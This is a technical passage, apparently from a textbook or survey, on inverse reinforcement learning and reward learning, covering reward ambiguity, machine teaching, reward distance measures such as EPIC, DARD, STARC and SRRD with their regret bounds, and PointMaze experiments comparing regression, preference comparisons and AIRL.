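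### How this fits with AIRL's guarantee

This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' theorem that AIRL can recover a reward that works under all dynamics, because the two theorems allow different kinds of reward. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, so the two outcomes of advancing can have different rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute and this part of the ambiguity disappears.

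Some potential shaping can remain. A reward on states and actions can still assign 0.9 to advancing, as in the blocked-passage example. AIRL's guarantee rules out this shaping too, apart from a constant, because it restricts the reward to states and requires the dynamics to link all the states.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the true reward has this form. In the two-cell task it does not, because quitting and finishing start from the same cell and earn different rewards. A designer can get around this by adding a state that the agent enters only when it finishes, and rewarding that state. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is always possible in principle, but the learner may have no data about the added states. In that case, restricting the form of the reward imposes an assumption about the task that may be false.

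### Which feedback narrows the reward fastest

The ranking of data sources holds for unlimited data but can change when data are scarce. Larian, Lin and colleagues study this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of cell the agent is in, so the learner only needs to find the weights. They also assume that the teacher never makes mistakes.

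Each answer then rules out some of the weights. If the teacher prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ_1 − Φ_2) ≥ 0,

where Φ_1 and Φ_2 are the discounted totals of each feature along the trajectories. With two features, every possible w is a point in a disc, and each answer cuts the disc in half along a line through the centre. The fraction of the disc that survives all the cuts measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

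Larian and colleagues compare demonstrations and preference comparisons with two other types of feedback, corrections and emergency stops. A teacher corrects the agent by supplying a better version of what it did. If she makes an emergency stop, she implies that staying put would be better than carrying on.

In a small grid, with five queries of a single type, demonstrations narrow down the possible reward functions the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration counts as one query but gives many constraints on the reward, while a comparison gives one, because a demonstration shows that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative in every state visited.

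With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the others. An optimal demonstration only shows how the best trajectory compares with others from the same starting state, so a complete set of comparisons already contains that information. Comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories, about which demonstrations may reveal nothing. The proof assumes that at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations.

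It is less clear when comparisons overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues describe a crossover as the budget grows, but in their measurements with 1 to 20 queries, demonstrations always left the smallest region, and comparisons came close only at 15 to 20. They also count a demonstration and a comparison as using the same amount of the budget, although demonstrating a task usually takes a person much longer than choosing between two clips.

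### Learning from several environments

Even unlimited feedback of every type can leave the reward ambiguous if it comes from a single environment. In a house where every route starts by crossing the rug at the front door, no demonstration or comparison will show whether the robot should avoid rugs, because all trajectories cross the same one at the same moment. A robot that learns the wrong weight for rugs may then take the wrong route in a house where it can go around the rug.

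Larian and colleagues' theorem concerns the differences in feature totals between all pairs of trajectories that are possible in an environment. If a second environment allows a difference in some direction that no combination of differences from the first can produce, then some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment and fails in the second. In 200 random six-cell grids, they found that the layout strongly affected how much ambiguity remained, with some layouts leaving only a thin wedge of possible weights and others a large region.

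Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses both the environments and the feedback:

1. It lists every distinct cut that any available feedback in any training environment could make.
2. It repeatedly adds the environment that offers the most cuts not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer all of them.
3. Within those environments, it repeatedly adds the piece of feedback that makes the most new cuts, until it has made all of them.

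A standard IRL method then infers the weights from the selected feedback.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grids of 6 × 6 cells and on 50 layouts of a task where the agent must reach a goal without touching lava. In the lava task, the true reward weights were −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. They held out ten environments of each kind for testing and repeated everything ten times. The baseline used the same number of queries but chose them at random.

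The measure was regret, here the true return that an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. In the grids, HSCOT's regret on the held-out environments was zero for every type of feedback. In the lava task, its regret averaged over the layouts was 0.000 with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections but 0.188 with emergency stops, which is noticeably worse than the paper's description of "near zero" throughout suggests. The baseline's regret was higher in both tasks.

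HSCOT needed few environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava layouts, while the baseline used 5.2 and 7.1. With comparisons, HSCOT used 6.3 and 7.5, while the baseline used 7.2 and 7.9. These numbers are so similar that most of the benefit must have come from choosing the right environments and questions, not from how many it used.

The baseline's results show how much the choice of questions matters. When the queries were random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the lava task, even though they are the weakest type of feedback in theory. The stops tended to happen just before the agent entered lava, which the reward penalises most. Two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them revealed little.

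HSCOT chooses well because its teacher already knows the true reward weights and the dynamics of every training environment. A designer who knew that much could write the reward down directly. The experiments show how little feedback can be enough in principle, but a learner has to find informative questions without knowing the true reward, as in Villin and colleagues' work on choosing mazes. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also addresses the learner's problem, selecting environments in which the expert's behaviour should be most informative. It extends AIRL to demonstrations from several environments and reports rewards that are more robust to unfamiliar dynamics.

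### Acting well when several rewards fit

Sometimes no more data are available and the agent has to act while the reward is still ambiguous. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most algorithms then pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. The choice often depends on arbitrary details of the optimisation, and the user isn't told how wrong it might be.

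They propose considering all the rewards that fit the feedback, which they call the feasible set. For each possible decision, they calculate the loss it would cause under the least favourable reward in the set, and they choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case loss that remains measures how inadequate the feedback is for the purpose.

This gives a finer answer than Skalse and colleagues' test, which only asks whether all the rewards that fit lead to the same result. Suppose an agent has three actions and two rewards fit the data:

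| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The best action is different under A and B, so the data fail the test. An agent that always takes action 1 loses nothing if A is true and only 0.1 if B is true. Taking action 1 about 91% of the time and action 2 otherwise slightly reduces the worst-case loss, to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli, who use this example, recommend taking the two actions equally often, but that would lose 0.5 if A were true.

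They also demonstrate the approach on a simulated three-lane road, where a user called Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. The learner receives feedback in the form of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories.

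The rewards that fit this feedback produce answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The actual error was 0.19. But since the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. Someone who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would not know that.

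Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst-case loss over the rewards that fit the data, because they assume no prior probabilities for those rewards are available. With such a prior, a Bayesian learner would minimise the average loss instead. When the task is to output a reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may not fit the data itself, because it lies between several that do.

Rob-ReL only estimates how much better one policy is than another, so other uses need other algorithms. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, and a mistake by the teacher may exclude it. If even the best decision has too high a worst-case loss, as can happen when the demonstrations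 come from an environment with different dynamics, the user has to collect more feedback or accept the risk.

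## How a learned reward is scored, and what a good score guarantees

A learning algorithm returns a single reward function even when the data fit several, and researchers then have to evaluate it. They can do this in benchmarks because they know the true reward and hide it from the learner.

### Training an agent as a test

The usual test is the rollout method, which trains an agent on the learned reward. A poor result may only mean that the training failed. In Wulfe and colleagues' Bouncing Balls task, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. Agents scored 9.6 on average after training on the true reward and 12.0 after training on a shaped version of it. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap came from the training alone, but a rollout test would have ranked the true reward below the shaped one.

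The method can also pass a bad reward, as in the A, B, C example. Gleave and colleagues give another example, two reward functions for a 3 × 3 grid. The same route is best under both if every move succeeds, but one of them gives a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff beside the route. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under that reward is a detour with a penalty of 1, but a test in a grid without slipping will never reveal this difference.

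Comparing rewards through rollouts is also slow, because it requires training agents. Gleave and colleagues estimate that this would take over four hours for 25 comparisons in a very simple task, while a rough version of their distance took 17 seconds. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds that learning a policy by trial and error may be unsafe in healthcare or driving.

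### Building the EPIC distance

Subtracting one reward function from the other and measuring the size of the difference is an unreliable alternative. Multiplying a reward by 100 produces a large difference but doesn't change the best behaviour. A reward with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, even though the negative favours the opposite behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first removes the differences that don't matter. To remove potential shaping, it calculates m(s), the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and replaces each reward function R with a canonical version:

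C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

M is the average of m over random states. The next state in these averages doesn't depend on the current state or the action. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The average for s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

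Suppose there are two rooms, x and y, and a single action that can lead to either. The true reward is 1 for moving from x to y. The shaped version uses a potential of 1 for y and 0 for x, with γ = 0.9. The average weights both rooms equally.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| x to y | 1 | 1.9 | 0.275 |
| y to x | 0 | −1 | 0.225 |
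| y to y | 0 | −0.1 | −0.225 |

For the move from x to y, the true reward gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. The shaped reward gives 1.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) − 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.2, which is also 0.275.

The next step is to draw transitions from a coverage distribution and calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so this takes care of the other harmless difference. The distance is then

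D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Because of the square root, D is noticeably above 0 even when the correlation ρ is high. For example, D is 0.1 when ρ = 0.98.

In the two-room example, a reward of 1 for moving from y to x, instead of from x to y, has a distance of 0.10 from the true reward. The distance is small because an agent has to alternate between the two moves to keep earning either reward. A reward of 1 for staying in y has a distance of 0.83.

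Both steps are necessary. Earlier researchers had compared two rewards by plotting whole-episode returns under one against returns under the other. Gleave and colleagues turned this into a distance, but it gave 0.56 for two equivalent rewards, because shaping changes the return by a different amount for each starting state. They also tried using gradient descent to find the closest pair of equivalent rewards. This was slower than training agents and gave a distance of 0.58 for the same kind of pair.

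Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with. One option is to build a good approximation once, from a large set of human data. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the approximation, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Gleave and colleagues also suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, although methods that share a bias would also produce similar rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances such as EPIC mainly for data sets that include the true rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise its EPIC distance.

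### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits regret. Let A be the true reward and B the learned one, with optimal policies π_A and π_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, the true return lost by following π_B instead of π_A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. It has to be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy is more than K times as likely to make any given transition as the coverage distribution is. If π_B makes some transition half the time and that transition is one in 1,000 of the test data, K is at least 500.

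A simpler version of the bound shows where K comes from. Suppose the two rewards differ by ε on average over the test data. Under the learned reward, π_B is at least as good as π_A. It can only be worse under the true reward if the learned reward undervalues what π_A does, overvalues what π_B does, or both. The regret is therefore at most the total error along π_A plus the total error along π_B. At each step, the expected error along either policy is at most Kε, because no transition is more than K times as common there as in the test data. Adding up the discounted steps gives

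regret ≤ 2Kε / (1 − γ).

The bound applies to any environment, including one whose dynamics differ from those of the training environment, as long as K is large enough for the optimal policies in that environment. The regret goes to zero as the distance does.

However, the bound often guarantees very little at realistic distances. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. No policy can then have a regret above 200, so the bound is only informative if K times D is below 0.125. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution gives them all equal weight, K can be as high as 40,000, in which case D has to be below about 0.000003. If each action leads to one particular cell, only 400 combinations can occur. Giving equal weight to just those limits K to at most 400, and D then only has to be below 0.0003.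 Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and advise against including impossible ones.

A large EPIC distance does not prove that regret will be high. If the agent's actions have no effect on the next state, every policy has the same return under a reward that depends only on states, so even a completely wrong reward of this kind causes no regret. No distance that ignores the dynamics can rule out such cases.

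### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own measure. The agent is in a maze and has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, far from the agent on the other side of the wall, where it gives a larger reward than at the goal.

| Behaviour that supplied the test data | EPIC distance from the true reward |
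|---|---|
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Random | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

On the expert's data, the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward was the same as that between the true reward and itself, which was 0.00005 because of sampling error. On random data, Mirage scored better than every reward the tested algorithms learned. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

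The expert heads straight for the goal and random agents rarely get past the wall, so neither visits the mirage state often enough to affect the correlation. The mixture follows the expert and then acts at random, with a 5% chance of switching at each step, so it often gets around the wall and then wanders off.

Mirage does not contradict the regret bound. The best policy under Mirage goes to the mirage state, which is very rare in the expert and random data, so K is enormous for those data. But nobody could have inferred this from the distance of 0.017. Calculating K requires knowing where the optimal policy for the learned reward will go, and the reason for using a distance was to avoid having to find that out. Gleave and colleagues point out that the rollout method has the same limitation, since it too can only test visited transitions.

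### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over independently chosen pairs of states, and in most of these pairs the second state can't be reached from the first in one step. This does no harm if the formula for the reward is known, but a learned model was never trained on such transitions and may give them arbitrary values.

Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Bouncing Balls with a reward that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on this reward learned the task as well as agents trained on the shaped reward, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64. A network they trained by regression also led to good behaviour, yet its distance was 0.69. They then trained a second network on randomly paired states, so that its training data included the kinds of transitions that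 EPIC evaluates. Its distance was 0.014, so the impossible transitions seem to explain the first network's large distance.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) corrects this by drawing the next states from a model of the dynamics, so that m(s) averages only over moves that are possible from s. The last term changes too:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γE[R(S′, A, S″)].

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The potentials still cancel. The regression network's DARD distance was 0.028 with a ready-made model of the dynamics and 0.029 with a learned one.

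The last term can still contain impossible transitions. If an agent on a line moves from 5 to 6 and each step changes its position by 1, S′ can be 4 and S″ can be 7. No single step leads from 4 to 7. But the states in such pairs are at least close together, and the reward models performed fairly well on them.

Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the dynamics, so its scores only apply if the dynamics stay roughly the same after deployment. It also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in a maze where the reward is the negative distance to the goal. Subtracting the neighbours' average reward then removes most of the signal and leaves the model's noise. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

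### Bounds in both directions

EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards, but regret matters relative to how much the agent could have gained. Losing 1 point is minor if the best policy earns 1,000 points more than the worst, but it is a total failure if the best policy earns only 1 point more. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that EPIC does not limit regret in this relative sense. For example, two rewards can agree on very large values for impossible transitions and have opposite signs on all the small values for possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the correlation is close to 1 and the distance close to 0, but the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other.

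EPIC also assigns a nonzero distance to rewards that are interchangeable in a given environment, such as the two rewards for the sticky passage in the previous section. It removes shaping, but neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution of reward between possible next states.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove both. One version works as follows:

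1. Choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculate its expected return V(s) from each state under the reward in question.
2. Replace the reward for each action with its average over the possible next states, E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).
3. Divide the result by its overall size.
4. Do the same for the other reward, with the same policy, and measure the distance between the two results.

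The expression in the second step is the advantage of the action under π, which is the expected return from taking that action once and then following π, minus the expected return from following π from the start. In the two-cell task, an agent that chooses at random has an expected return of 0.5 from s1 under the true reward and −0.5 under the shaped one. Finishing from s1 has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the true reward and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 under the shaped one. The advantages of the other three moves also match, so the distance between the two rewards is zero.

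Write J_1 and J_2 for the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the second reward rates policy π_2 at least as highly as π_1, then

J_1(π_1) − J_1(π_2) ≤ U × (max J_1 − min J_1) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. Unlike EPIC's original bound, this covers any two policies, so it also applies to an agent that has not finished training. They prove a matching lower bound as well. For some pair of policies that the second reward ranks this way, the loss is at least another constant L times the same range and distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties can differ from it only within constant factors. The theorem doesn't say that U is small.

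These guarantees hold for only one set of dynamics. In the sticky-passage example, the two rewards have a STARC distance of zero when the passage sticks 10% of the time, but their optimal actions differ when it sticks 50% of the time. The EPIC distance between them is above zero even at 10%. Skalse and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act, but a designer who doesn't know those dynamics has a reason to prefer EPIC.

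Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Measuring size differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one way of measuring size, combined with EPIC's canonical form, gave a correlation of only 0.052.

In larger environments, STARC distances must be estimated from samples and an approximate V. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The negative of the true reward scored 1.71, and two other rewards scored between these values. The order was right, but a user could have learned very little from the 0.90 alone. Skalse and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate because noise can only increase the estimated distance.

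### Missing transitions

Estimating V for STARC takes repeated computation, which Nyanhongo and colleagues think conflicts with the aim of avoiding policy learning. They address a different problem, data that contain only a few of the possible transitions. EPIC's averages rely on the data linking every state to every other. If most of these links are missing and the calculation still divides by the full number of links, the shaping no longer cancels.

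They show this with eight states, a reward of 1 for every transition and random shaping. The canonical reward should always be 0, and with complete data it was. With about a third of the transitions missing, it varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 2.84. With 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, so the effect of the shaping was much larger than the reward itself.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the transitions that follow s and s′ in the data, as DARD does, but keeps EPIC's comparison with the data set as a whole. The potentials of several groups of states then don't cancel, so SRRD adds four more average rewards, for transitions out of each of these groups, and chooses their destinations so that all the potentials cancel in pairs.

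Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on leftover shaping that is lower for SRRD than for DARD, and lower for DARD than for EPIC. The proof assumes that two equivalent rewards share the same sampled transitions and that few of the transitions that follow the dynamics are missing. In their experiments with sparse data, SRRD consistently outperformed both. It was also better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent when rewards were inferred from the behaviour of different agents.

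SRRD makes better use of the available transitions but can't reveal errors on transitions missing from the sample. If no samples come from near the mirage state, Mirage and the true reward are identical on the data, so every distance calculated from those data is zero.

### Low error and strong optimisation

A reward model's error on held-out data has the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues note that a low error shows only that the model is accurate on the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

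Suppose an agent has to choose once among 10,000 actions, and the best has a true reward of 1. The learned reward is correct for every action except one, which is worth 0 but is given 2. The average error is 0.0002, and a test on 1,000 random actions would miss the mistake about 90% of the time. An agent that looks at ten random actions and takes the one with the highest learned reward will pick the overvalued action once in 1,000 attempts. If it looks at 5,000 actions, it will pick the overvalued one half the time, and if it looks at all of them, it always will. The learned reward and its test error are the same in each case, but a more thorough search is more likely to find the overvalued action.

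A low enough average error guarantees low regret even under the strongest optimiser, but how low it must be depends on how well the test data cover the agent's actions. Here K is 10,000, because the agent always takes an action that makes up only one in 10,000 of the test data. By the simpler bound, regret is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.000005. If the whole error comes from overvaluing that one action, it must be overvalued by less than 0.05. If some actions never appear in the test data, no K is large enough, and even zero error does not guarantee low regret.

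Limiting the optimisation also helps. If training can at most double the probability of any transition compared with the test data, K is 2 for the resulting policy. This limit prevents the agent from concentrating on rare mistakes, but also on rare successes.

The bound adds the learned reward's error along the truly best policy to its error along the policy it favours. Expert data cover the first policy, so they can reveal good behaviour that the reward undervalues. They provide little information about the reward's error along the second policy, which is why Mirage looked perfect on them.

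Random data include some samples of everything near the starting state, but K grows quickly with distance from it. If reaching a state takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent gets there about once in a million attempts, while an agent that optimises a reward at that state can get there every time.

Data from the learner cover the second part of the bound. In the example with 10,000 actions, checking once what the trained agent does would reveal the mistake. But correcting the reward and retraining may lead the agent to another mistake, so new data have to be collected as the policy changes. This is why Cabi and colleagues' and Christiano and colleagues' systems use repeated rounds of labelling. The learner's data also can't show that the reward undervalues something the agent never tries.

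Combining expert data with data from the fully trained learner covers both parts. If half of the test data in the example came from the best action and half from the overvalued one, the average error would be 1 instead of 0.0002. AIRL trains its reward on a similar mixture of the expert's and the generator's steps. But by the end of training, the generator behaves much like the expert, and neither still visits the states that a new agent reaches when it starts training on the finished reward and acts at random.

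## Experiments that compare the methods in simulated control tasks

Gleave and colleagues tested regression, preference comparison and AIRL on the same hidden reward in PointMaze, the simulated maze Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. As in those tests, the wall is in a different place in the test maze than in the training maze, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into it.

The experiment compared four reward models trained in the training maze: one by regression, one from preference comparisons and two with AIRL. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action. Each model's EPIC distance from the true reward was measured, and new agents were then trained on the model's reward with PPO, using nine random seeds in each maze. Returns in this task are negative, so returns closer to zero are better.

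The distances in the table come from the mixture of expert and random behaviour. A distance of D corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2D². For regression, the distance is 0.026, so the correlation is about 0.999.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Correlation | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | 1.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | 0.999 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
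| Preference comparisons | 0.057 | 0.994 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | 0.67 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −0.60 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Regression and preference comparison recovered the reward almost perfectly, and agents trained on either model did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on either AIRL reward failed in both mazes. The AIRL reward on states and actions correlated negatively with the true reward. The other had a correlation of 0.67, but a correlation that high does not ensure that agents will succeed, since agents also failed when trained on Mirage, the reward designed to fool the distance measures, which had a correlation of 0.68 on the same data.

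The experiment doesn't show whether regression or preference comparison is better. Their returns in the training maze have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. In the test maze, agents trained on the preference model had higher returns (interval −5.22 to −4.88) than agents trained on the true reward (−7.14 to −5.82). Returns are measured with the true reward, so no learned reward can have a better optimal policy. The difference must come from how well PPO optimised each reward.

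### Good generators, bad rewards

AIRL's generator policies, by contrast, did about as well in the training maze as agents trained on the true reward, scoring −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the reward on states and actions. But new agents trained on the finished rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for transitions the generator makes but not for those a new agent makes. AIRL's training procedure makes such a gap likely. Early on, the generator wanders around the maze, and the discriminator learns to mark its wrong turns as unlike the expert's behavior. Once the generator heads straight for the goal, it no longer produces data from the rest of the maze. Further updates can then change the network's values there without any data to correct them.

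Suppose the final learned reward is 0.8 per step at the goal and 1 in a corner that the generator has stopped visiting. The generator keeps going to the goal and never receives the higher reward. A new agent starts by acting at random, finds the corner and learns to stay there. The results for the state-only reward fit this explanation. Both ends of its interval in the training maze round to −27.3, so all nine agents got nearly the same bad return. A reward with a clear optimum in the wrong place seems a more likely cause than training runs that failed by chance.

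The reward's dependence on the training maze's dynamics can't fully explain the failure. A reward on states and actions can encode the expert's advantage function, which depends on where actions led in that maze, and this would give the reward a large EPIC distance. But an agent trained in the same maze on the correct advantage function should still learn to reach the goal. Leftover potential shaping doesn't explain the failure either.

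Even "reasonable for the generator's transitions" is true only in a narrow sense. On the expert's data, the distances were 0.520 for the state-only reward and 0.930 for the other, which correspond to correlations of 0.46 and −0.73. A reward can keep a trained generator performing well without resembling the true reward on the transitions it passes through. A successful generator is therefore poor evidence that AIRL has found a reward that can be used to retrain agents.

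### What each method had to work with

All four reward networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the AIRL models also had a network of the same size for the shaping term. The models differed much more in their training data and tuning.

| | Regression | Preference comparisons | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact rewards for 10 million time steps | Error-free labels for 5 million time steps, in five-step segments | 100,000 time steps from an expert and 1 million from the generator |
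| Settings | Tuned for this study | Tuned for this study | Defaults, apart from a longer run |

If each segment appeared in only one pair, the preference model learned from about 500,000 comparisons. A person would need between 400 and 700 hours to make that many, at the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The regression model had a very large amount of error-free data, of the most informative kind in the theoretical ranking. Its success confirms that a small network can represent this reward and that supervised learning can learn it, but provides little evidence about regression on human scores.

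AIRL needed far less supervision, but more demonstrations might not have helped, because another 100,000 steps from an expert who goes straight to the goal would cover the same part of the maze.

Because AIRL's results varied so much between runs, Gleave and colleagues trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. They note that AIRL did worst despite this advantage. They don't specify whether they judged the runs by the generator's return. If they did, the selection favoured good imitation and did not necessarily pick the best reward. They also say their aim was to evaluate distance measures, not learning methods.

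The regression and preference models also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of behaviour that the researchers later used to score them. Scores on other data show how much this mattered.

| Test data | Regression | Preferences | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.572 | 0.776 |
| Expert behaviour | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.930 |
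| States from random behaviour, paired at random | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.573 | 0.771 |
| Artificial states drawn from a bell curve | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.541 | 0.628 |
| A policy that goes to the wrong corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| Random behaviour in a tiny area away from the goal | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.713 | 0.558 |

Regression and preference comparison lose much of their lead on unfamiliar data. The correlation between the regression model and the true reward is only 0.68 on artificial states and close to zero in the tiny area, a square with sides of 0.09 at a distance of 0.5 from the goal. The true reward probably varies so little in that square that the model's small errors are larger than the variation. The tiny area is the only test in which an AIRL reward beats the regression model. Gleave and colleagues report that the ranking changes for only one of the unusual distributions,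 but in their figures the two AIRL rewards also swap ranks on the wrong-corner data.

The distances have very narrow confidence intervals, less than 1% either way for the learned rewards. But as Wulfe and colleagues point out, the repeated measurements used different samples from a single data set. The intervals therefore reflect how precisely the researchers measured one trained model of each kind. A second model trained with the same method could have a different distance, which matters most for AIRL because its runs vary so much.

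### Other results from the same maze

Fu and colleagues had reported the opposite result for AIRL. Their state-only reward still worked after the wall moved. AIRL rewards also transferred between mazes in experiments by Qureshi and colleagues and by Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

All of these experiments trained new agents on a finished AIRL reward, which failed when Gleave and colleagues tried it. The choice between PPO and SAC, which Zhang and colleagues blame for other failures, doesn't explain the different results, because the failed rewards also came from AIRL with PPO. The implementation and settings may explain them. Gleave and colleagues used an existing open-source version of AIRL and changed only the run length, while the other teams were proposing, extending or defending the method and had more reason to make it work.

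The form of the true reward may have contributed too. According to Wulfe and colleagues, it depends on both the state and the action, so a state-only reward can't match it exactly. But AIRL without the state-only restriction did even worse. The experiments show that AIRL can recover a usable reward in this maze, but not reliably with standard settings. The state-only version transferred better in all of them.

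The result for regression was not completely stable either. Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression model on the same task with the same reward-learning settings. Its EPIC distance on random behaviour was 0.015, lower than the original 0.036, but agents trained on it had a return of −8.02, compared with −4.73 for agents trained on the true reward. The gap in returns is about three times its standard error. Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the original returns and did not find out why. The return of −8.02 is still far better than that of any agent trained on AIRL rewards in the original comparison.

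### Exact scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues had earlier compared regression with preference learning, but did not include AIRL. They used a program with access to the true reward as the teacher. In one version, the program indicated which of two segments had the higher total reward. In the other, it provided the total reward of a segment, and they fitted the reward model to these totals by minimizing squared error.

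Comparisons worked much better than regression in the simulated robot tasks, with 700 labels and five runs per task. In the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and generally three runs, the two methods often performed very differently, but neither was consistently ahead.

The robot result is surprising because an exact total contains far more information than a comparison of two segments. The problem must be how the algorithm used the scores, which fits the researchers' explanation that the rewards varied too much in scale. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, regression was not consistently worse. A loss that depends less on the largest totals might also have helped in the robot tasks, but they did not test one.

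Several differences could explain why regression did so well in PointMaze, most obviously the amount of data. With 700 labels, a few segments with large totals can dominate the fit, whereas 10 million labels also give a network plenty of information about small rewards. The rewards in PointMaze also change gradually from one position to the next, so extreme values are less of a problem.

The labels also differ. Christiano and colleagues provided one total for each clip of one or two seconds, and the model had to divide it among the steps. Their agents learned while the reward model was still changing, and as an agent improves, it produces clips with totals that earlier labels did not cover. In PointMaze, the reward models were complete before the new agents started learning.

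Tuning may partly explain why the results differ. Christiano and colleagues developed their system for comparisons and tried scores as one of several modifications, whereas Gleave and colleagues tuned regression separately. Christiano and colleagues also measured only the agents' returns, so their experiment doesn't show which reward model was closer to the true reward.

Neither experiment tested the main practical argument for comparisons, which is that people make them more consistently than they give scores. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked better than scores even though the scores were perfect, so the gap could be larger with human scores.

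### Two tasks with millions of labelled steps

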